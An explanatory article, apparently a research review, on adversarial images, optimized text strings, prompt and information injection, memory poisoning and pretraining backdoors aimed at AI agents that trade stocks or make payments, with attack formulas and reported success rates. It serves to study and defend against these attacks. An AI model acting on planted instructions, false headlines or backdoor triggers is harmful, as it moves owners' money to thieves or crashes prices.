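# Adversarial examples, model inversion and backdoor triggers in AI agents that handle money

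## How an agent that handles money works and where it can be attacked

Adversarial examples, model inversion and backdoor triggers are three kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. Researchers developed them mostly in the 2010s on classifiers, which are programs that take an image or a record and return a label, such as "stop sign" or "high risk". Companies have since built foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) and connected some of them to brokerage accounts, cards and crypto wallets. When an attack makes a classifier return the wrong label, the harm depends on what somebody does with that label, but a model connected to a brokerage account can place the wrong order itself.

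An agent is a foundation model that software runs in a loop. It reads inputs, chooses an action and carries it out through tools, which are functions for tasks such as placing an order, sending a payment or opening a web page. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, uses the narrower term "autonomous financial agent" for software that holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and payment networks. This definition excludes chatbots that only advise, tools that wait for a person to confirm, and older trading bots that follow fixed rules.

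### One decision, from headline to order

An owner might tell an agent to manage a position in one stock. Each morning, the program around the model collects prices, trading volume, a few technical indicators, the day's headlines and perhaps some social media posts. A shopping agent would collect product pages instead. An agent that operates a browser often gets a screenshot, which the model converts into the same kind of internal representation as text. The program may also search notes and documents from earlier sessions and pull out the ones that resemble the present situation, a step called retrieval.

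All of this goes into the context, the single sequence that the model processes when it makes the decision, along with the owner's and developer's instructions. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give the owner's words more weight than a web page's. But models only learn this from training. Nothing in the architecture enforces it, which processes a stranger's sentence the same way as the owner's.

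The model then writes its answer. For the trading agent that Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, use as their test subject, the answer has four parts:

$$\pi(m_d, x_d) = (\alpha_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $m_d$ is the market data for day $d$, and $x_d$ is the news and other text. The agent outputs an action $\alpha_d$ (buy, sell or hold), the number of shares $q_d$, and the prices $tp_d$ and $sl_d$ at which to take a profit or cut a loss. The agent is 130 lines of Python around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Many academic designs divide the work among several model calls in the roles of analyst, researcher, manager and trader.

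Ordinary code called a parser extracts the fields from the model's answer and turns them into a tool call. Several brokers now accept such calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. A simple parser checks only that the action is one of the permitted words and that the quantity is a whole number. It can't detect whether the model sold because of a real event or an invented one. The broker executes the order, the result goes back into the context, and the loop starts again.

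### Weights, context and memory

An attacker can interfere with this process at several points, which differ in who can reach them and how long the interference lasts.

The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Training sets them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the open web. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights using far less material. It uses examples of good answers and usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model toward the answers they prefer. A financial firm may fine-tune the model again on its own data. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while the agent trades. To corrupt them, an attacker has to add material to the training data, which is called data poisoning, or distribute a tampered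 model and hope that people build on it. Either way, the attacker has to do the work long before any payoff, but the corruption affects every agent that runs on those weights.

The context, at the other extreme, lasts for one decision or session. Anyone whose words end up in it has a chance to influence the outcome, and if the agent reads social media, that includes anyone with an account.

Stored memory sits between the two. Entries outlast a session, so if an attacker gets a false or malicious one into the store (memory poisoning), the agent may retrieve it weeks later. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so a copy of the agent with an empty memory would behave normally, and an investigator who tests only the model will find nothing wrong.

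*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of 15 academic trading designs, divides attacks a little differently, into those on the sources an agent reads and those on the agent itself. It also includes the case in which a compromised agent becomes an attacker, because its trades move prices that other agents then read.

### How much the agents do on their own

Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy by what is left for people to do.

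| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyzes data and makes recommendations | Take every action themselves |
| 1, supervised | Proposes transactions, and executes pre-approved types within strict limits | Approve the exceptions |
| 2, delegated | Executes a broad range of transactions within policy constraints | Review periodically |
| 3, fully autonomous | Manages a portfolio or a financial operation | Set goals and constraints, with no oversight of single transactions |

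Some products on sale span more than one level. Robinhood, a US brokerage, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. By September 29, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, and most are presumably lookups, such as checking a price, although Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes the agents as "transacting" that often.

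On the same day, Robinhood announced agents inside its ordinary app, for customers who would never connect one themselves. Roberts puts the customer base at roughly 29 million. In the demonstration he describes, the user names the agent, picks one of three models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions in plain English. The agent can reach only the money in a dedicated account. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but they can switch this requirement off at any time. Doing so moves the product from close to Level 1 to close to Level 2. The number of people who switch it off matters more for security than the number of accounts.

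Agents still handle small sums. In late October Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is around $1,700 an account if the number of accounts had not grown since September, and less if it had. Robinhood's customers hold nearly $400 billion on the platform in total, so agents control less than a tenth of one percent of it. Tenev also said that adoption was accelerating.

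Interactive Brokers, a larger and more professional broker, went from supervised to delegated trading within five months. On June 1, it launched a connection to Anthropic's Claude that required the client to approve every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). In July, it allowed nearly any tool that supports MCP to connect, but the client still had to turn each drafted instruction into an order (Interactive Brokers, 2026). In October, it introduced Autonomous Trading, which lets a qualifying client put cash into a separate partition of the account, where the agent can place its own orders in stocks and equity options only.

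Public, a smaller US brokerage, launched before either, offering agents to selected members from March 31 for jobs such as buying options when an index drops or moving cash out of a checking account once the balance passes $20,000 (Public, 2026). FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* repeats the company's assurance that an agent "only ever does what you tell it to do". If so, these agents are closer to the old rule-following bot with a plain-language interface, and a false headline is unlikely to affect them unless the customer's rule mentions news. Roberts adds that eToro and Coinbase also let users connect their own agents.

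Level 3 is easiest to find in crypto. Mao and colleagues' main example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model either controls a wallet's private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign transactions. They also cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in payments between agents on the Virtuals platform, with no escrow or verification.

Shopping agents tend to keep the buyer more involved. Amazon began testing one, Buy for Me, in April 2025. The customer chooses a product that Amazon does not sell and confirms the details, and the agent completes the order on the brand's own website. Any agent that shops on the open web has to read pages written by people who want it to buy.

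### The attack families

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered by optimization so that a model produces a wrong output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. They changed the pixels of a photograph very slightly, in a pattern calculated from the model, and the classifier gave the picture a different label although it looked the same to a person. A perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one pixel or feature, usually keeps such changes small. Against an agent, the altered input might be a product photo or part of a screenshot, and the attacker would want a particular action, such as a click on one seller's button, rather than a wrong label. Optimization can also produce strings of text that steer a language model. Many deployments have no person reviewing the input, so these strings can go unnoticed even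 though they often look like gibberish.

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer confidential information. In 2014 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and showed that someone who knew a patient's dose and a few demographic facts could use the model to infer the patient's genetic markers. A year later Fredrikson and two co-authors recovered recognizable faces from a face-recognition model using little more than a person's name. With language models, the more common attack is extraction, in which the attacker gets the model to reproduce stored text. An agent can leak more than a bare model can, because in addition to training data it holds hidden instructions, memory entries and, for a trading agent, its owner's positions and strategy. Neither attack moves money by itself, so the attacker still has to find a use for the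 information.

A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model or agent misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated one in 2017 by adding mislabeled pictures to the training data of a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier performed normally on ordinary signs, but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. Routine testing tends to miss a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. For a financial agent, the trigger could be a phrase in a headline, a date, or a market event such as a sudden price drop. An attacker can also plant the rule in an agent's memory without changing the model's weights.

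Prompt injection, the attack that people who build agents worry about most, came from outside this tradition. It uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instruction. The attack is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads while working, such as an instruction on a web page for any visiting agent to send a payment to a certain address. An adversarial example succeeds because the model finds something in the input that a person would not. In a prompt injection, the model interprets the words much as a person would but wrongly treats them as an order from someone entitled to give one. An attacker can write a prompt injection without optimization or knowledge of the model's internals. The two attacks can overlap, since an attacker may use optimization to find wording that a model is more likely to obey.

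Wang and Saxena's benchmark separates out a further variant, information injection, in which an attacker places a false statement, containing no instruction, where an agent will take it as evidence. For example, a news-trading agent is supposed to act on reports of a chief executive's arrest, so a fabricated report can make it lose money even though it follows its owner's instructions exactly.

### What the attacker can see, and what a success rate means

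In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would shift the output. The attacker can use them to optimize the input efficiently. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models are closed, so nobody outside the two companies can run white-box attacks on agents that use them. The standard workaround is to prepare the attack on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model.

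Studies use the term "black-box" for attackers with different degrees of access. Wang and Saxena's benchmark assumes an attacker who can only post in public. That attacker does not know the agent's prompt, model or weights, cannot touch its code or training data, cannot take over a major news outlet, and has no trading capital. A real attacker may be able to do more, because anyone who can open a brokerage account can choose from the same few models as the victims and test attacks on a near copy of their agents.

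Studies report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal is met. The goal varies from study to study, so two percentages may not be comparable at all. In Wang and Saxena's benchmark, an attempt succeeds if the injected text changes the agent's action or the number of shares from what the agent decided without it:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{decision in run } r \neq \text{baseline decision}\right]$$

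The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the decision changes and 0 when it does not, and the main evaluation uses $R = 10$ runs. Any change counts because any change can be worth money. For example, an attacker can sell a stock short (a bet that it will fall), publish the fake bad news, and buy back after the agents have sold. But read literally, the rule also counts a purchase of 101 shares instead of 100 as a success. The baseline run sets the model's randomness to zero while the attacked runs allow a little, so some changes could be noise, and the success rate is most informative when compared with the rate at which decisions change without an attack. Success rates would be lower in a study that required the agent to send money to a named account, although that outcome is much worse.

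Repetition also makes an attack more likely to succeed, so one that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. But attacks on many agents that run the same model on the same news are not independent. A given news item may fool nearly all of the agents or almost none, and an average success rate does not show this.

### When the output is a payment

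Software has made payments on people's behalf for decades. Mao and colleagues say the new element is the combination of autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks in natural language. A wrong transaction also has different consequences from a wrong label or a bad paragraph. A bank can often reverse a disputed card charge, but no bank can reverse a confirmed transfer on a blockchain. After an unwanted stock sale, the owner can buy the shares back, but only at the current price. Who bears the loss is also unsettled. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares acting on an agent's suggestion to acting on something from the internet or a friend.

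Attacks on agents that handle money are also easier to profit from. An attacker who fools an image classifier usually needs a further step to make money, whereas redirecting a payment delivers the money directly. An attacker who triggers a trade can profit through the market without accessing the victim's account. Even a low success rate can then be worthwhile if attempts cost almost nothing.

An attacker can also target a news feed that many agents share. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. People and conventional trading programs reacted by selling, and the S&P 500 index lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Agents that share a model and a news source could react even more alike. In the simulated market that Wang and Saxena built for their review of trading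 designs, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. Each simulated agent sold its whole position in a single order, which is harsher than what a customer with a cap on order size would see. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts is also small compared with the daily trading in a large company's shares, but in a thinly traded stock, a few hundred agents selling in the same minute could account for most of the trading.

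## Three views of which attacks matter

Security researchers disagree about which of these attacks an agent's owner should worry about. Some study the model and treat its learned behavior as the weakness. Others study thieves, who have so far had little need for attacks built by optimization. A third group assumes that somebody will fool the model and studies what the model can then do with the money. Several researchers belong to more than one group.

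### The learned model as the weak point

A model learns to distinguish real invoices from fake ones by fitting a function to examples, without anyone writing down the rule. Developers then check the function on more examples of the same kind. But it returns an answer for every possible input, and an attacker can search for errors among the vast majority of inputs that nobody will ever test.

A simple case shows why the search tends to succeed. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ pushes every one in the direction that raises the score, which then moves by

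$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

Each change is tiny, but the total grows with the number of inputs $n$, and even a small photograph has more than 100,000 pixel values. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered this explanation in 2014. Real networks are more complicated, though, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field has struggled to fully understand why the weakness exists.

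Attempts to repair it have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and got around seven of them. The title refers to defenses that only hid the gradient, which the standard search needs to find misleading inputs. Those inputs still existed, and a search adapted to the defense found them. Carlini and others wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most proposed defenses soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests.

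Much the same has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules). The designers of most of these defenses had reported almost no successful attacks, but they had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks or with weak search methods. Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers that adapt. An automated attacker proposes texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. None of the 12 defenses held up. Several were detector models that screen text before the main model acts on it, but a detector is also a neural network, and the attacker can search for text that gets past both models.

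Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the problem harder. With images, researchers could limit the attacker to small pixel changes and run a strong algorithm within that limit, so a defense that survived had passed a meaningful test. There is no comparable limit on the ways to phrase a misleading message. People still find better phrasings than algorithms do, so a developer can't automatically generate the worst cases and train against them. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any progress on the worst case. The worst case matters more for an agent that handles money, because a thief can keep trying.

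Training can also teach a model a rule that its developer never wanted. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues, including Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Javier Rando, planted such a rule only by adding documents to the pretraining data. Many of the documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as in what looked like a programmer's note about a routine fix. The later training was clean, yet the finished agent still ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, it did as well on ability tests as an agent with no backdoor.

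### What thieves do when a cheaper way exists

Showing that an attack is possible does not show that anyone will bother with it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, start from economics. The group includes researchers from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, and it treats crime as a business in which people pick the cheapest method that works. The reasoning fits in one line. If a successful attack is worth $V$, a plain method works with probability $p_0$ at cost $c_0$, and a sophisticated one works with probability $p_1$ at cost $c_1$, the sophisticated one is worth using only when

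$$(p_1 - p_0)\,V > c_1 - c_0$$

Optimization adds little when a plain email already works fairly often. Attackers also have to put in working time and risk getting caught. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale mark in common, rather than the optimization itself.

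"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reports a search for real-world gradient attacks that found almost nothing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The researchers also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords). In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to check. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that could conceivably be adversarial examples. The tricks on those pages were crude. The phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and on some they had left out the name or logo. Phishers have used methods like these against text-recognition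 software for decades.

This evidence is incomplete because the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A really good adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page whether its maker used gradients. In their slides for a 2023 talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

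They also object to studying the model in isolation. They describe Facebook's spam defenses, which have four layers. The system first checks whether a script is at work, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether it behaves like a spammer's, and finally runs a classifier on the content. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Academic papers mostly test attacks on a single classifier that returns a result for every query. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses that the four top security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, a fifth included experiments on a real system, and three gave any cost in dollars.

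When researchers do measure the effort an attack takes, they tend to count queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would pass them while the pages still looked the same. The winning team used only 320 queries, but its two members took until the last day of the six-week contest. A one-person team that used 608 queries had finished on day 12. Both teams relied on knowing web pages well.

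Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws, reached a similar conclusion with generative models. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, and they advise testers to look at the whole system. In one video-processing product, the vulnerability was an outdated software component with no connection to the model. The team's talk at the BlueHat India security conference, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), argued that traditional failures still come first, even though prompt injection gets the attention. One of its examples was login credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product.

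For an agent that trades, the equivalent would be the key that connects it to the broker. An attacker who finds that key in a public code repository can place orders directly, without fooling the model. Other attackers can write an instruction in plain English on a page the agent will read, as thieves have already done, or publish false news. In 2013, hackers needed only the password to a news agency's account to publish a false report of explosions at the White House.

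Thieves' preference for cheap methods is a good guide to present attacks on agents, but it could change quickly. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* draws on spam and phishing filters from before companies connected language models to money. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions, partly because outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and were never meant to query it. Attackers can't see the gradients of the leading closed models either, but they can buy queries to those models and practice their attacks. The engineering that Berlin called expensive has also become cheaper, since Nasr and colleagues had language models write and refine much of the attack text. Both changes lower $c_1$, and $V$ rises as people put more money into these accounts.

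### What a fooled model is permitted to do

Banks assume that cashiers can be deceived, so they limit what each one can pay out and require a second signature above that amount. A growing body of work applies the same logic to agents, using what *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) calls system-level defenses. The designers of these defenses assume that the model is inherently vulnerable, so they restrict what can direct the program and where its data can go.

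*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known statement of the idea. In their design, ordinary software locks in the plan from the owner's request before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote, and the model stays as easy to fool as it was. For trading agents, Wang and Saxena call for confirmation of news from a second source, a way to halt trading that doesn't depend on the model, and loss limits outside it.

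A hard limit, meaning a restriction that ordinary software enforces outside the model, gives a kind of assurance that better training can't. Suppose a wallet refuses to send more than $200 a day and its owner checks it once a week. A thief can take at most $1,400 between checks, whether the attack works one time in a hundred or every time. The owner can calculate this maximum without knowing anything about the model, and evidence about broken defenses doesn't change it, because the calculation already assumes that the model has failed.

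The limit provides this assurance only if the model can't change or override it. If an agent can add names to its own list of approved payees, the list doesn't protect against an attacker, who would start by asking the agent to add one. A spending cap written into the agent's instructions isn't a hard limit either, because an attacker who fools the model can get it to ignore the cap.

Checks elsewhere in the payment system may not help. Mao and colleagues examined the layers of these systems in pairs, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of funds and settlement. They derived 12 routes by which a failure in one layer could cause harm in another without triggering the second layer's defenses. If a sentence on a web page leads an agent to send a payment, the signature will pass the network's check because the agent did sign it.

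Limits reduce what an agent can do for its owner. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", welcomed the 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The paper describes agents deliberately built so that they cannot take on arbitrary tasks, and argues that the added security is worth the lost usefulness. A customer might disagree, since a shopping agent that may only buy from ten approved stores will miss bargains elsewhere. Companies sell agents on the promise that they can handle whatever comes up, so they face commercial pressure to loosen the limits.

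### Where the views are compatible

Some of the people who break defenses also design limits. Carlini, Florian Tramèr and three others wrote both *The Attacker Moves Second* and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They had seen many attempts to fix the model fail, so they had good reason to build something that does not depend on fixing it. Microsoft's red team also holds more than one of the three views. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend simple attacks, but they also advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output and leak any private information in that input.

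The dispute over gradients has mostly faded for language models. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods for text unreliable and recommend working with the words directly, and in their tests human attackers did best. This is close to what Apruzzese and colleagues had said about criminals. But attackers can still optimize without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. A thief needs only a chatbot subscription to do the same thing, by having the chatbot reword a message until a test copy of the victim's agent obeys.

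Researchers disagree about how good a defense has to be. Nasr and colleagues hold that a few days of rented computing should not be enough to defeat one. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in a defense that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because most attackers are like that. Which standard suits an agent with a wallet depends on whether attacks can be reused. A thief would lose money by spending $5,000 on computing to rob one account that holds $1,700. But if the same text works on every agent that runs the same model, the thief can spend the $5,000 once and use the text on thousands of accounts. The stricter standard then makes sense even when each account is small.

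### Five questions that divide them

The remaining disagreements come down to five questions that evidence can help to settle.

1. Do crafted inputs survive all the way to an action on closed models? An image or string prepared on a surrogate must transfer to the closed model, survive resizing or compression, hold its effect among everything else in the context and produce a particular action instead of a mere mistake. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, the whole attack would work about 6 percent of the time. People who regard the model as the weak point expect better search to raise that figure. Those who study thieves doubt that anyone will try while a plain sentence does the job.

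2. Are planted instructions or planted falsehoods the greater danger? Much of the defensive work so far teaches models to ignore orders from strangers, or stops such orders from changing the plan. Neither helps against a false headline, and an agent that gets better at following its owner's wishes may act on a convincing lie more reliably. On the other hand, a falsehood can only push the agent toward something it might have done anyway, whereas an instruction can name the thief's own account.

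3. Can an outsider get a trigger into weights or memory? An attacker who poisons pretraining data has to get text past a developer's filters and hope that it survives later training. Rando and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that later training can overwrite such poison, and that experiments on leading models cost too much to run. Hu and colleagues have since trained models from scratch to test the idea, but far smaller ones than those that trade. An agent's stored notes look easier to reach, since the agent may write them itself from whatever it has just read.

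4. Does inversion yield anything worth stealing? A thief who can get a password has little use for a model's training data. An agent's current positions and the price at which it will sell are another matter, because somebody who knows them can trade ahead of it. Their value depends on the size of the account. For the average agentic account at Robinhood they would hardly repay the effort, while a fund's would be worth a lot to a competitor.

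5. Do outside limits suffice when the harmful action is a permitted one? A list of approved payees stops a transfer to a stranger, but a trading agent must be free to sell, and a sale prompted by a hoax looks to the broker like any other sale. A cap on order size still limits what one owner loses. It does less to protect the price when many agents sell the same stock within their caps, and a falling price is all that an attacker who has sold short needs.

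## Whether crafted images and strings can steer what an agent does

A seller who wants shopping agents to pick its product usually controls one photograph and a few lines of text on a page full of competing products. For a crafted photograph to produce a sale, the model has to misread it, and the agent has to click the seller's button as a result. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly in separate experiments on different models.

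### How small changes add up

The search for an adversarial image is an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y^{*}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $x$ is the original image, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes. The model is $f$, the output the attacker wants is $y^{*}$, and the loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from $y^{*}$. The constraint is the perturbation budget. A common choice, $\epsilon = 8/255$, limits the change in each color value to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which few people would notice in a photograph.

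The linear classifier from the previous section shows why so little is enough. A small square photograph, 224 pixels on a side with three color values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the weights have an average absolute size of 0.001. Changing one value by 8/255 then moves the score by about 0.00003, which is nothing. But an attacker who matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight gets

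$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a shift of 4.7 can raise that probability from 9 percent to 91 percent. The attacker gets such a large shift only by knowing which way to push each pixel. Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because most of its pushes cancel out. With weights of equal size, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.012, nearly 400 times less.

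The same sum gives a much smaller result for a seller who can alter only one product photo. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes an attack in a mock web shop with five products in a row, where the altered photo covers 6.7 percent of the page. If the weights were spread evenly over a screenshot of that page, altering the photo could move the score by 0.32, compared with 4.7 for altering the whole screenshot. Real models don't weight a page evenly, and a model choosing between products presumably relies on the photos more than on the margins. Still, an attack that works on a whole image can be much weaker when the image is a thumbnail on a larger page.

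### Following the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights running from inputs to output, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed computing it once and spending the whole budget in one step:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size. On a linear classifier with a separate cap on every pixel, this single step is the best possible attack, because even a pixel with little influence may as well change by the full amount allowed. On a neural network, the gradient is accurate only near the starting point, so one long step can overshoot. Later attacks therefore take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

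Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, use the repeated form with momentum to alter product photos:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\lVert \nabla_\delta L\rVert_1}, \qquad \delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_k - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1})\big)$$

The momentum term $g$ is a running total of past gradients in which older ones fade at a rate set by $\mu = 0.9$. Each step changes a pixel value by $\alpha = 1/255$, and the clip function reduces any change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed. Before each step, the program may also resize and pad the screenshot at random so that the pattern can't depend on one exact grid of pixels. The attack takes 50 steps, or about 45 seconds on one data-center chip. On an open agent, the full attack succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent without momentum and 71 percent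 without the random resizing.

### Getting at a model from outside

Attackers who target a closed model have to work from open surrogate models. A pattern computed on one surrogate often exploits a quirk of that model alone, so attackers look for a pattern that works on several, hoping the closed model shares whatever weakness the surrogates have in common.

The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, an open model from OpenAI that encodes pictures and captions as lists of numbers, with matching pairs close together. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, use three of them. Their method, O-Attack, starts from a source picture and a target picture with different content and alters the source until the surrogates encode it much like the target. Leaving out a similar term for captions, it maximizes

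$$\operatorname{mean}_{m,j}\, s_{m,j}(\delta)\;-\;\lambda\,\operatorname{var}_{m,j}\, s_{m,j}(\delta)$$

where $s_{m,j}$ is the similarity between the altered picture and the target according to surrogate $m$ under random crop $j$. Three surrogates and ten crops give 30 scores at each step. The variance term penalizes a pattern that does brilliantly on one surrogate and badly on the others. Nie and colleagues also compare the pictures at several of the surrogate's late layers, where earlier methods used only the last. They had found that a surrogate and a victim model can resemble each other more just before the final layer than at it.

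The test used pairs drawn from 1,000 source and 1,000 target images, and the optimization did not query the victim models. An altered image of a butterfly was described as a person asleep in bed with cats, and one of an ostrich as a family riding an elephant. The attack succeeded on 77.2 percent of images with GPT-5.4, 81.6 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, a small and cheap Google model. The average success rate across six commercial models was 60 percent with one surrogate model and 81 percent with three.

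These figures depend on the budget and the definition of success. The budget was 16/255, twice the common one. At 8/255, success on the same three models fell to 52, 40 and 53 percent. An attempt counted as a success when another language model rated the victim's descriptions of the altered picture and the target as more than 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the rating instructions, descriptions of the same subject with details missing can score 0.5 to 0.7. Many answers mixed the two pictures. For example, when a picture of a toy fire engine was altered to pass for a picture of geese, a model described geese beside a colorful dock. Some models called such images surreal or digitally manipulated, which a developer could treat as a warning.

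In a test closer to a decision, from the same paper, Nie and colleagues asked newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whether pictures contained unsafe content such as violence. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3 percent to 9.1 percent, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 caught from 65.7 percent to 1.0 percent. A program that publishes whatever the model passes would have published nearly all of the altered unsafe pictures. More reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.5 either. It misdescribed 70 percent of the altered images with high reasoning effort, up from 64 percent with none.

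The history of these attacks supports the prediction that better search will beat newer models. M-Attack, an earlier method, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on GPT-4.5 and other models of its generation, according to its designers. In Nie and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 29 percent of the time on GPT-5.4. The two papers may measure success differently, but newer models do seem more resistant to M-Attack. O-Attack then reached 77 percent using the same three surrogates. It takes about four minutes per image on a gaming graphics card, and the code is public, so this step, which was once expensive enough to deter thieves, now costs almost nothing.

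These experiments made the attacker's job easier in one respect, though, because the altered picture was the entire visual input and the model only had to describe it, answer a question about it or judge it. An agent on a shopping page also processes prices, competing photos and its owner's instructions.

### Strings of text

Text is harder to optimize than an image because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixel values can. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to use gradients anyway. They appended a string of meaningless tokens (the word fragments that models process) to a forbidden request and searched for a string that would make the model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. The gradient gave a rough estimate of which replacements for each token might help. The program tried a batch of them, kept the one that lowered the loss most, and repeated this hundreds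 of times. By running the search on several requests and more than one open model at once, they found strings that also worked on some closed models, fairly often on GPT-3.5 and hardly ever on Claude 2.

In principle, the same search could find a string that makes an agent write a particular order. This attack has become less practical because a filter that measures how improbable a text is can catch such gibberish. An attacker can instead rework the wording directly, as Nasr and colleagues recommend to testers, and produce a well-tuned prompt injection in ordinary-looking sentences. Optimized strings are now mainly a research tool.

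Gradient-based optimization still works more smoothly on images than on text, but image attacks seem to transfer a general meaning to other models better than exact wording. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported that images optimized to make one model break its rules seldom worked on another. It is easier to make a closed model describe sheep in a picture of a motorboat than to make it write a specific command. A seller may only need an agent to misidentify a product, since the agent may then buy it without being told to.

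### From a wrong description to a wrong purchase

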